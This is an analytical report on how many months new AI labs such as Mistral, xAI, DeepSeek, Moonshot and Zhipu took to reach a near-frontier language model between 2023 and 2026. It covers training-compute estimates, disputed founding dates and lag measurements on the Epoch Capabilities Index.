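# How long new AI labs took to build a near-frontier model, 2023 to 2026

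## What a new lab has to do before it has a frontier model

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. Developers build a neural network, a mesh of simple calculating units, and train it on a huge collection of documents rather than writing rules for its behaviour. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the network predicts the next token well across the collection. These strengths are called parameters, or weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more.

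OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many new labs then set out to match the leading developers. Some came close within a year and a half, others took three years or more, and some have still not done so. The frontier is the level of the best model released by a given date. A near-frontier model is at most six months behind the frontier at release. This report covers the time from the start of a lab's serious work to its first near-frontier model.

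### From founding to release

A new lab first has to raise money. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars in data, specialised labour and computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments. A start-up can begin with less if it is willing to take the risk. Arcee AI, an American company of 30 people, had raised just under $50 million in total and spent $20 million of it on a single 33-day training run, VentureBeat reported.

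The core team can be small. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that hosts and builds open models, says that pretraining something like Meta's Llama 3 today takes two or three people, provided they have enough chips. Those people need to know how to do it already, and the guide's own example, SmolLM3, had only 3 billion parameters. A lab that also wants its model to handle images, many languages or long reasoning needs more people.

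The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel. A lab can buy them or rent them from a cloud provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says pretraining usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs, though the Chinese lab DeepSeek used 2,048 for the model it released in December 2024. Meanwhile, staff collect text, remove duplicates and harmful material, and balance the sources. This work long took more labour than computing, but labs increasingly use existing models to write some of the training text. Arcee's data partner generated 10 trillion tokens that way in about a month, using up to 2,048 GPUs.

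Before a long training run, the lab trains small models to find out which design and which mix of data work best, changing one thing at a time. Developers call these tests ablations. Hugging Face's standard test model had 1 billion parameters, and eight GPUs could train it in a day and a half. The team ran over a hundred ablations and found that it could safely reject a change that hurt a small model, but needed to test a helpful change for longer. Experiments, debugging and one forced restart took 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

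The main run takes an even smaller share of spending at larger companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax, over periods running into 2025, were 12% and 23%. Most of the rest paid for exploration, so a newcomer that learns from the leaders what works should be able to build a near-frontier model for much less. The three cases support that only weakly, since Zhipu, a follower, spent nearly the same share on final runs as OpenAI. Newcomers can still inherit some knowledge more cheaply. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, based its Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published design instead of inventing one.

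A lab can also use small training runs to predict how well a large one will perform. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, released in March 2023, by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the curve as L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the model's prediction error, C is the computing used in training, and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error.

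The next step is pretraining, in which the model is trained on trillions of tokens to predict each one from those before it. This takes weeks or months and can go wrong, as when Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

Post-training turns the base model into a useful one. Staff train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human judges prefer or that a program finds correct, as in mathematics and coding. In 2023 OpenAI reported that post-training made GPT-4 easier to steer but did not improve its exam results, which came from pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of progress since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computing while a model works on its answer.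 Labs that started later had more to learn about post-training than those that started in 2023.

Testing and release come last. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it, with more than 50 outside experts looking for dangerous behaviour. A developer can release a closed model, which customers can use only through the company's own service, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further.

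A lab can do much of this work at the same time. It can hire while it raises money, and it can prepare data while it runs experiments that help decide what data to keep. Hugging Face kept experimenting during its main training run. Other steps depend on earlier ones. Pretraining cannot start until the lab has working chips, a settled design and a good part of the data. Post-training needs a base model, although a lab can practice on a smaller one, and the final safety tests need the finished model.

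Arcee shows that a small company can go through these steps quickly. According to Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, it first trained a model of 4.5 billion parameters to find out whether it could do the job at all. It then trained two more, of 6 and 26 billion parameters, and was already training its large model when it released them. The company says the whole process took just over six months. OpenAI, which was ahead of other labs and had nobody to copy, took far longer over GPT-4. It spent two years rebuilding its software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, and trained an earlier model, GPT-3.5, as a test run.

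The final pretraining run did not take up most of the time in either case. If that run takes two or three months, a two-year gap between two labs must have other causes, such as a wait for money, people or chips, or earlier models that fell short.

### How to measure a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training one released model. A rule of thumb gives it for most language models:

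training compute in FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Its methods page, *Estimation*, explains why training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4.

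The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, in which parts of the model consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), the router in DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, picks 8 experts out of 256. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about one in eighteen, on any one token. The idle parameters take up memory but require almost no arithmetic.

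The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the sum is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting all 671 billion parameters would make the result eighteen times too high. The same rule gives 1.3 × 10^24 for Arcee's large model, which has 13 billion active parameters and, according to the newsletter Interconnects, trained on 17 trillion tokens.

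DeepSeek's chip use is consistent with the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could have done 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the estimate implies they ran at about 35% of their peak. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. DeepSeek did part of the work in a faster 8-bit format, and the share is nearer 23% when measured against the 8-bit peak.

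The rule covers one successful training run and none of the experiments before it. The same is true of DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which is GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The rule also requires two numbers that many labs don't publish. OpenAI published neither for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI based its estimate for GPT-4 on second-hand reports and gave it its least precise grade, which means the true value could plausibly be about 30 times higher or lower.

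### GPT-4 as the first target

When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI led the field by a wide margin. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Google's U-PaLM, the highest-scoring general language model from another company, scored 70.7%, and a Google model with extra tuning for the test scored 75.2%. GPT-4 beat such specially tuned systems on every academic test OpenAI reported except one reading-comprehension test.

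GPT-4 also stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks, for roughly a year. No model since has held first place for much more than three months. For most of 2023, then, any lab trying to catch up to the frontier had the same model to match.

OpenAI didn't disclose how it built GPT-4, but it published the model's benchmark scores, so a new lab could run the same tests on its own model and see how far it had to go. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model series, credits GPT-4 with setting the pattern for how developers report results. DeepSeek-V3's base model scored 87.1% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-4, but 21 months after GPT-4's release. OpenAI had newer models by then, so matching GPT-4 was a much smaller achievement than it would have been in 2023.

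### The labs, and why their speed matters

Eight developers supply most of the evidence on how long the catching up took:

- xAI is Elon Musk's American AI company and makes the Grok models.
- Mistral AI is a Paris start-up that made its name with open-weight models.
- DeepSeek is a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu AI, also in Beijing and now trading as Z.ai, has its roots in Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
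- MiniMax, in Shanghai, sells video generators as well as language models; like Zhipu, it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, was an early builder of open-weight models that rebuilt its team in 2025 and released Muse Spark the following April.
- Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and cars, came late to large models with its MiMo series.

A few start-ups founded after 2023 join them.

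How quickly new labs can build a near-frontier model affects how long any leader can expect to stay ahead and how many companies end up sharing the market. It matters at least as much for safety rules, which have to cover developers that may not exist when legislators draft them. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The quickest new labs started from nothing and had a near-frontier model in half that time.

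Rules that single out models by their training compute may also cover too many models while missing some capable ones. Epoch AI projected that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, perhaps too many for that threshold to remain useful to regulators. Yet DeepSeek-V3, which was comparable to the leading closed models of its day, used about a thirtieth of that compute. A regulator watching only for very large training runs would have missed it, and because DeepSeek released the weights, no later rule could have recalled the copies.

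## When the clock starts: founding, pivot or restart

One could reasonably time a new lab from any of four dates, which can be months or years apart. Each date suits a different question.

- Legal founding is the day the company comes into existence on paper. Counting from it shows how long a new company needs, fundraising and hiring included. Company registers make the date easy to check, but a company can exist before it has any staff, or for years before it trains a language model.
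- Public announcement is the day the founders tell the world. Counting from it shows how much warning rivals and regulators had. Founders pick this date to suit themselves, and a lab that keeps quiet for a year looks a year faster.
- First serious work on large language models is the point at which a team makes building them its main job. Counting from it shows how long catching up takes. It is also the hardest date to pin down, since nobody has to register it.
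- First access to a large cluster, meaning hundreds or thousands of linked chips, is the point at which big training runs become possible. Counting from it leaves out the wait for chips and shows how well a team uses them. Few labs publish the date.

The table gives these dates for twelve labs. Five are start-ups not named so far: StepFun in Shanghai, 01.AI in Beijing, and Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI in the United States. A "c." marks a month that is usually given for the lab, but without a filing or company record to support it, so it could be off by a month or two. A dash marks a missing date.

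| Lab | Legal founding | Public announcement | First serious work on large language models | First large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 9 March 2023 | 12 July 2023 | by April 2023 | thousands of GPUs reportedly bought by April 2023 |
| Mistral | February, April or May 2023 (disputed) | by 13 June 2023 | April to June 2023 | rented, after June 2023 funding |
| DeepSeek | c. July 2023 | c. April 2023, by its parent fund | c. April 2023 | before founding, through its parent fund |
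| Moonshot | c. March or April 2023 (disputed) | c. October 2023 | at founding | – |
| Zhipu | 11 June 2019 | – | 2020 | by May 2022 |
| MiniMax | June 2021, December 2021 or 2022 (disputed) | – | January 2022 | – |
| StepFun | c. April 2023 | c. March 2024 | at founding | – |
| 01.AI | c. March to May 2023 (disputed) | c. March 2023 | at founding | – |
| Safe Superintelligence | c. June 2024 | c. June 2024 | at founding | – |
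| Thinking Machines | c. February 2025 | c. February 2025 | at founding | – |
| Reflection | c. March 2024 | c. March 2025 | change of direction c. October 2025 | – |
| Meta's new lab | none (part of Meta) | c. June 2025 | restart c. June 2025 | before the restart |

### Disputed dates at Mistral and MiniMax

Sources give three dates for Mistral's founding. Mistral AI says April 2023. École Polytechnique (2023), where two of the founders studied, says February, but in the same notice it describes a December funding round as coming "just eight years after its creation". If "years" was a slip for "months", that also points to April. Mobile World Live says May, which fits The Irish Times' *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023), published in mid-June. The founders may be counting from their decision to start and the newspapers from the registration, though none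 of them explains the difference.

Mistral can't have done much training before June 2023. Its first employee joined on 5 June, eight days before its first big funding round. Ahlgren reported in *Mistral AI secures €105M in Europe's largest-ever seed round* that much of the money would go on renting computing power. Mistral Large came out on 26 February 2024, about twelve months after the February date, ten or eleven after the April one, and under nine after the first hire.

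MiniMax's founder incorporated its parent company in the Cayman Islands on 30 June 2021. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* gives the founding date as December 2021, when the first outside investors paid in, and MiniMax says it was founded in 2022. Research began in January 2022, with a little over ten research staff and about $80,000 of spending that month, and the first text model was ready by April. January 2022 is therefore a better starting point than the date of incorporation or first outside investment.

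### xAI: incorporated in March, announced in July

xAI's formation and announcement dates are undisputed, but they are four months apart. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's online business register, gives 9 March 2023 as the formation date of X.AI Corp. Musk announced the company on 12 July, according to Wikipedia.

The company's existence was publicly known between March and July. The Verge's *Elon Musk founds new AI company called X.AI* (2023) described the filing in April, with Musk as director and the head of his family office as secretary. It also cited a Business Insider report that Musk had bought thousands of GPUs for a generative AI project. Buying that many chips counts as starting work, so July is too late a start date. March may be slightly too early, because the filing shows two officers but no research team.

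Counting from xAI's announcement instead of its incorporation shortens the interval by four months, whichever model is used as the endpoint. An interval of 18 months becomes 14 (22% less), and one of 28 months becomes 24 (14% less). That could change xAI's place in a ranking of the fastest labs, but it could not make a fast lab look slow.

### Zhipu before ChatGPT

Zhipu's starting point is much harder to choose. Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, two computer science professors at Tsinghua University, founded the company with colleagues on 11 June 2019, the date given by DIGITIMES. According to Turing Post, it first built knowledge graphs, which are databases of how people, things and ideas relate to one another. TechNode's *Alibaba-backed Zhipu AI preps IPO, first among China's top six AI unicorns* (2025) dates its focus on large language models to 2020.

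The team released GLM-10B, a model with 10 billion parameters, in 2021. That December, Tang's research group at Tsinghua decided at a brainstorming meeting to train a far bigger model that anyone could download. It was meant to be at least as good as OpenAI's GPT-3, in Chinese as well as English. GPT-3 dated from 2020 and worked mainly in English, and most people had no access to it.

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually frank history of the project. The group made its first attempt in January 2022, on a small number of sponsored GPUs, and soon realised that it had badly underestimated the difficulty. Hardware failed at random. Training runs diverged (the model's errors grew instead of shrinking), and the software could not properly resume a run from a saved copy. More than 30 preliminary trials at the 100-billion-parameter scale failed. In March the group was still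 short of chips, so it tried several other machines, including ones with Chinese-made Ascend and Sunway processors, and had to adapt its code to each.

Zhipu solved the chip problem on 26 April by sponsoring 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs apiece, or 768 GPUs in all. Training started on 6 May and finished on 3 July, after 400 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that comes to

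6 × (130 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^9) ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about a tenth of what DeepSeek-V3 took two years later. The project had lasted seven months up to that point, and the final run had taken only two of them.

GLM-130B was roughly level with GPT-3, a model two years older, beating it by 0.9 percentage points on the MMLU test. But by the time ChatGPT appeared, the GLM-130B researchers had already pretrained a very large model, which most of the labs in the table had not yet attempted.

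The turn to chat models has no clear starting point either. According to *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the team began training GLM-130B to follow instructions before ChatGPT came out, and ChatGPT "further motivated" the work. The developers wrote most of the example answers themselves. Their chatbot, ChatGLM, launched on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. In the slide deck *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, Tang (2023) conceded that ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed a generation gap in his group's research on large models.

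Zhipu released its next flagship, GLM-4, on 16 January 2024, ten months after GPT-4. That date is a convenient end point for comparing the start dates. An improved version from May 2024 still scored slightly lower than GPT-4 on MMLU, at 83.3% against 86.4%.

| Zhipu's clock starts with | Date | Months to GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal founding | June 2019 | 55 |
| First focus on large language models | 2020 | 36 to 48 |
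| The plan for GLM-130B | December 2021 | 25 |
| ChatGPT's release | November 2022 | 13 to 14 |
| ChatGLM's launch | March 2023 | 10 |

The longest answer is more than five times the shortest. For xAI, by contrast, the choice of date mattered by a fifth or so.

Zhipu's clock could fairly start in 2023, on the view that the company began again after ChatGPT with a new target. The second and third generations of its small open ChatGLM model were pretrained from scratch, and the team also changed its network design on the way to GLM-4. The 2022 work also gave Zhipu no great lead in finished models. The first small ChatGLM scored 25.2% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would get 25%.

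But the people and their experience carried over. A team that has spent months learning why large runs diverge does not have to learn it again, and Zeng and colleagues credit GLM-4 to the lessons of the earlier generations. A lab founded in 2023 had to learn those lessons itself or hire someone who had. The fairest starting date for Zhipu is 2020, although it is also the vaguest. Starting with ChatGLM would hide three years of preparation and make the company look as quick as Mistral, while starting in 2019 would count the knowledge graph period as time spent chasing OpenAI.

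### Anthropic as an earlier yardstick

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, before ChatGPT, to build large models, so the choice of start date matters little. It released its first Claude model in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, around the end of GPT-4's year at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zeng and colleagues counted Claude 3 Opus among the state-of-the-art models of that spring. Counting from early 2021, Anthropic took a little over two years to release its first Claude model and a little over three to reach GPT-4's class.

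Anthropic took about three years with a well-funded team of experts, some of whom had worked on GPT-3, so three years was not slow. An entrant that needed 18 months was about twice as fast.

The comparison favours the later labs. For its first two years, Anthropic was working towards a level that no released model had reached. Labs that started in the spring of 2023 could use GPT-4, knew that such a model was possible, and could hire from a larger pool of experienced people.

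### The start date used from here on

From here on, the clock starts with a lab's first serious work on large language models. Starting at the announcement would make labs that first worked in secret look faster, and starting at legal founding would count the time Zhipu spent on knowledge graphs. Cluster dates are missing for most labs, and using them would leave out the search for chips, which a new lab has to do and which can be a large part of the delay.

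For a company set up to build these models, we treat legal founding as the start of serious work unless there is evidence that work began earlier. xAI's clock therefore starts in March 2023 and Mistral's in April 2023, the date Mistral itself gives. DeepSeek's also starts in about April 2023, when its parent fund announced the project, about three months before the company was registered. For Reflection, we count from its change of direction, and for Meta, from its restart.

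Zhipu and MiniMax both began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so strictly speaking neither is an entrant. They are still worth comparing with the others, but each needs two start dates: its first serious work (2020 for Zhipu, January 2022 for MiniMax) and ChatGPT's release. Counting from the release shows how fast a lab with some experience could respond once everyone had seen what OpenAI could do.

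Even when the same rule is used for every lab, the start dates of xAI and Mistral are uncertain by up to about four months. If the times two labs took differ by less than that, the difference may come from the timing of their paperwork rather than how fast they worked.

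## What counts as near the frontier, and how long each lab took

How long a lab took to build its first near-frontier model depends on what counts as near. One can define "near" by a fixed threshold, by how many months the lab is behind, or by its distance from the leader in points or rank.

The obvious fixed bar for "near the frontier" is GPT-4, the target of the labs that started in 2023. Anyone can check whether a model clears it, and it doesn't change when the leading models improve. But it gets easier to clear every year. Epoch AI puts Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, more than 22 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), yet Inkling was still about 11 months behind the frontier.

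A model's lag in months is the time between its release and the release of the first earlier model that was at least as capable. With this measure, the standard for being near the frontier rises as the leaders improve, and the lag is in months, like the founding-to-release times it is meant to help measure. But it requires a single score for models that may have taken different tests.

A gap in points or rank is the quickest measure to read off a leaderboard, but also the easiest to misread, because the result depends on the test and on whether one ranks models or companies. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, came first on a test of front-end coding, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems,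 K3 solved about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, and eighth on the ECI. All seven models above it on the ECI came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Moonshot ranked third among companies.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) emphasised the coding and chat rankings. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, judged the model as a whole to be at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six months.

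The main test is still a lag of at most six months, though the number is arbitrary. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14, so a Chinese lab has to do slightly better than average to pass. A three-month limit and the GPT-4 bar serve as checks.

### How the index works

The ECI rates AI models somewhat like chess players. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a capability, like a player's Elo rating, and each benchmark a difficulty, like a chess puzzle's. It also gives each benchmark a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models get better.

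Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines the three in one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises as C increases.

Two benchmarks that Epoch AI uses as examples have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. An increase in ECI from 145 to 150 should raise a model's ARC-AGI score from 48% to 72%, so a five-point gap can be very noticeable on a benchmark with a steep slope.

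Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results alone, with no assumptions about a model's maker, release date or training compute. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as results from other models connect them. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because a score near zero or 100% gives little information about how good the model is.

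The formula depends only on differences, so the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Those two scores have no error margin, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them.

Kimi K3 was excellent at web pages and mediocre at mathematics, a difference that a single score can't show. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. That may describe models better, but it would also produce four frontiers and possibly four different lags.

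### From points to months

The simplest conversion uses release dates. The figures below come from Epoch AI's table in the version that runs to early August 2026. For DeepSeek-V3, the calculation goes like this:

1. DeepSeek-V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and has an ECI of 133.1.
2. The models that had set a new record in the months before were GPT-4o (13 May, 128.8), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June, 130.0), OpenAI's o1-mini (12 September, 136.6) and its successor o1 (17 December, 142.7).
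3. The first of these to score at least 133.1 was o1-mini.
4. From 12 September to 26 December is 105 days, or 3.4 months. That is the lag, and it is under six months.
5. DeepSeek's clock started in about April 2023, so it took about 20 months. Starting from the company's registration in July would make it 17.

Step 3 is the weak point, because the record jumped by almost seven points between June and September 2024 and a model anywhere in that gap gets the same date. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that dating a model by the next record-holder above it underestimates its lag, while using the one below overestimates it. For DeepSeek-V3, the record-holder above gives a lag of 3.4 months and the one below, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gives 6.2. The true lag is somewhere between the two, and part of that range is over the limit.

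The alternative is to fit a line through the record-holders and find the date at which the line reaches the model's score. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. A least-squares line through the 13 reasoning models that set records gives

frontier ECI ≈ 137.3 + 1.18 × months since 12 September 2024.

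Kimi K3 scores 157.3. The line reaches that score after about 17 months, and Kimi K3 came out after about 22, so it was about five months behind. The release-date method gives a gap of 4.4 months. scaling01 got 6.1 months by fitting separate lines to Chinese and American models, using a preliminary score for Kimi K3.

A trend line has no steps, so a small change in a score makes only a small change in the lag. But it works badly when the pace of progress changes, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. GPT-4 had led for almost a year before that, and a straight line can't reproduce such a plateau. A line through the record-setting non-reasoning models puts the frontier at 127.5, the score of Mistral Large 2, in late November 2023, but nobody released a model that good until April 2024. Release dates are therefore the better guide for models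 from 2024, while for later models it is worth looking at both.

Point gaps alone would be even more misleading for that period. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, were each three points below the best model of the time, but V2 had a lag of 13.8 months and R1 a lag of 1.1 months. GPT-4 was already better than DeepSeek-V2 in March 2023, and the leading models took more than a year to gain another point and a half. By the time of DeepSeek-R1, they were gaining six points in three months.

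The next table applies both methods to the models that matter most for the result. The "range" column shows the release-date lag recalculated with the model's score at each end of its 90% interval. The range is only a rough guide because it keeps the other models' scores fixed, and most of those are uncertain too.

| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | First model at least as good | Lag in months | Range | Lag by trend line |
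|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 127.5 (122.6–129.2) | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 3.5 | 1.1–16.4 | – |
| Grok-2, December version | 12 December 2024 | 130.8 (125.8–131.9) | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3.0 | 3.0–21.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3.4 | 3.4–7.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
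| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 139.1 (136.4–140.3) | o1, December 2024 | 2.0 | 2.0–5.2 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 (146.7–149.4) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 | 5.7–9.4 | 7.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 (149.3–152.0) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4.6 | 4.6–8.0 | 7.3 |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 152.6 (150.7–156.6) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4.6 | 1.1–4.6 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 | 2.8–7.1 | 5.1 |

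The ranges for the first two models are very wide because GPT-4 led for so long. If Mistral Large 2 was really a little worse than GPT-4, a model at least as good had existed since March 2023, but if it was slightly better than its score suggests, it was almost level with the leader.

Epoch AI allows for error more carefully when it compares open-weight models with closed ones. It refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier record-holder if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. By that rule, the best open models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. The average rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher. The lags in the table follow this stricter rule.

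### How long each lab took

The next table gives the months from the start of serious work to the first model that passes each test, by release date. Zhipu and MiniMax each have two starting points. The GPT-4 bar is 126.2, the score of the version OpenAI released in March 2023. "By" means the model named is the lab's first large model with an ECI score, and an earlier model may have cleared the bar.

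| Lab | Clock starts | At most six months behind | At most three months behind | As good as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | April 2023 | 15 (Mistral Large 2) | not by August 2026 | 15 (Mistral Large 2) |
| xAI | March 2023 | 17 or 21 (Grok-2) | 21 (Grok-2, to the day) or 23 (Grok 3) | 17 or 21 (Grok-2) |
| DeepSeek | c. April 2023 | 20 (DeepSeek-V3) | 21 (DeepSeek-R1) | 20 (DeepSeek-V3) |
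| Moonshot | March or April 2023 | 33 or 34 (Kimi K2.5) | not by August 2026 | by 27 or 28 (Kimi K2) |
| Zhipu, from ChatGPT's release | November 2022 | 41 (GLM-5.1) | not by August 2026 | by 34 (GLM-4.6) |
| Zhipu, from first serious work | 2020 | 64 to 75 (GLM-5.1) | not by August 2026 | by 57 to 68 (GLM-4.6) |
| MiniMax, from ChatGPT's release | November 2022 | not by August 2026 | not by August 2026 | by 39 (MiniMax-M2.5) |
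| MiniMax, from first serious work | January 2022 | not by August 2026 | not by August 2026 | by 49 (MiniMax-M2.5) |
| 01.AI | March to May 2023 | no scored model passes | no scored model passes | no scored model passes |
| Thinking Machines | c. February 2025 | not by August 2026 | not by August 2026 | 17 (Inkling) |
| Meta's new lab | c. June 2025 | 10 (Muse Spark) | not by August 2026 | 10 (Muse Spark) |
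| StepFun, Safe Superintelligence, Reflection, Xiaomi | various | no scored model | no scored model | no scored model |

Among the labs founded in 2023, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek took 15 to 21 months to come within six months of the frontier, and Moonshot took nearly three years. Uncertainty about founding dates is too small to explain this gap, but its size depends somewhat on the six-month limit. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, was 6.8 months behind the frontier, so a seven-month limit would reduce the lab's time to 27 or 28 months, still the longest of the four.

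The order of the first three is much less certain. Their start dates could be off by up to four months, and so could xAI's finishing date. Mistral's 15 months also depend on a single model. If Mistral Large 2's true score was a point and a half lower, it was worse than GPT-4 and more than 16 months behind, and no later Mistral model in the table comes within six months. DeepSeek and xAI each have a later model that also comes within six months. DeepSeek-R1 arrived less than four weeks after DeepSeek-V3 and has a lag of 1.1 months anywhere in its interval. Grok 3's lag stays under six months across its interval and by the trend line, though using it instead of Grok-2 makes xAI's time 23 months.

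Only DeepSeek and xAI meet the three-month limit. Mistral narrowly missed it, with a lag of 3.5 months. Mistral Large 2 scored 0.11 points below GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024. If it had scored 0.12 points higher, the first model to match or beat it would have been GPT-4o, from May, and the lag would have been 2.4 months. Nobody can measure a model's ability that precisely, so this difference doesn't show that Mistral was in a lower class than DeepSeek in 2024.

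The choice of method matters most for Moonshot and Zhipu. By the trend line, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 were both 7.3 months behind, so neither counts as near the frontier. Moonshot would then have arrived only with Kimi K3, after 39 or 40 months, and Zhipu would not have arrived by August 2026, because its next model, GLM-5.2, was 8.6 months behind. Kimi K2.5 only narrowly qualifies by release date, since a score 0.8 points lower would have made its lag 7.6 months. Moonshot seems to have come near the frontier some time in the first seven months of 2026, while Zhipu can only be said to have been close to the limit.

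MiniMax's smallest lag in the table is 9.8 months, for MiniMax-M3 in June 2026. 01.AI's only large model with a score, Yi-34B from November 2023, was nine points below GPT-4. Epoch AI lists two later 01.AI models, Yi-Large and Yi-Lightning, but gives them no ECI, so 01.AI may have come closer than the table shows. Xiaomi may have too, since its MiMo models also had no ECI. Missing scores aren't grounds for counting either lab as a failure.

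The GPT-4 column is useful only for the first three labs, because Kimi K2, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.5 exceeded the threshold by at least 14 points and their labs had all released earlier models that Epoch AI did not score.

### Difficult cases

Grok-2 has two possible release dates. xAI announced the model on 13 August 2024, but Epoch AI scored the version that xAI released to developers on 12 December. The August version is unlikely to have scored as high, since that would have put it ahead of every model then available. But to be within six months of the frontier in August, it only had to beat GPT-4, which scored 4.6 points lower than the December version.

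For comparison, OpenAI's two updates to GPT-4o in 2024 raised its score by 0.6 points in total, and Mistral's November update to Mistral Large 2 raised it by 1.3. DeepSeek added 4.0 points to DeepSeek-V3 in three months, and Google added 5.5 to Gemini 1.5 Pro in four months. A gain of more than 4.6 points is therefore possible, but it would be large for an update. So the August version was probably near the frontier, and 17 months is the more likely answer for xAI.

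Grok 3's lag also depends on which date is used. xAI announced the model on 17 February 2025 and opened it to developers on 9 April. Using the later date raises the lag from 2.0 months to 3.7, which is over the three-month limit but well under six months.

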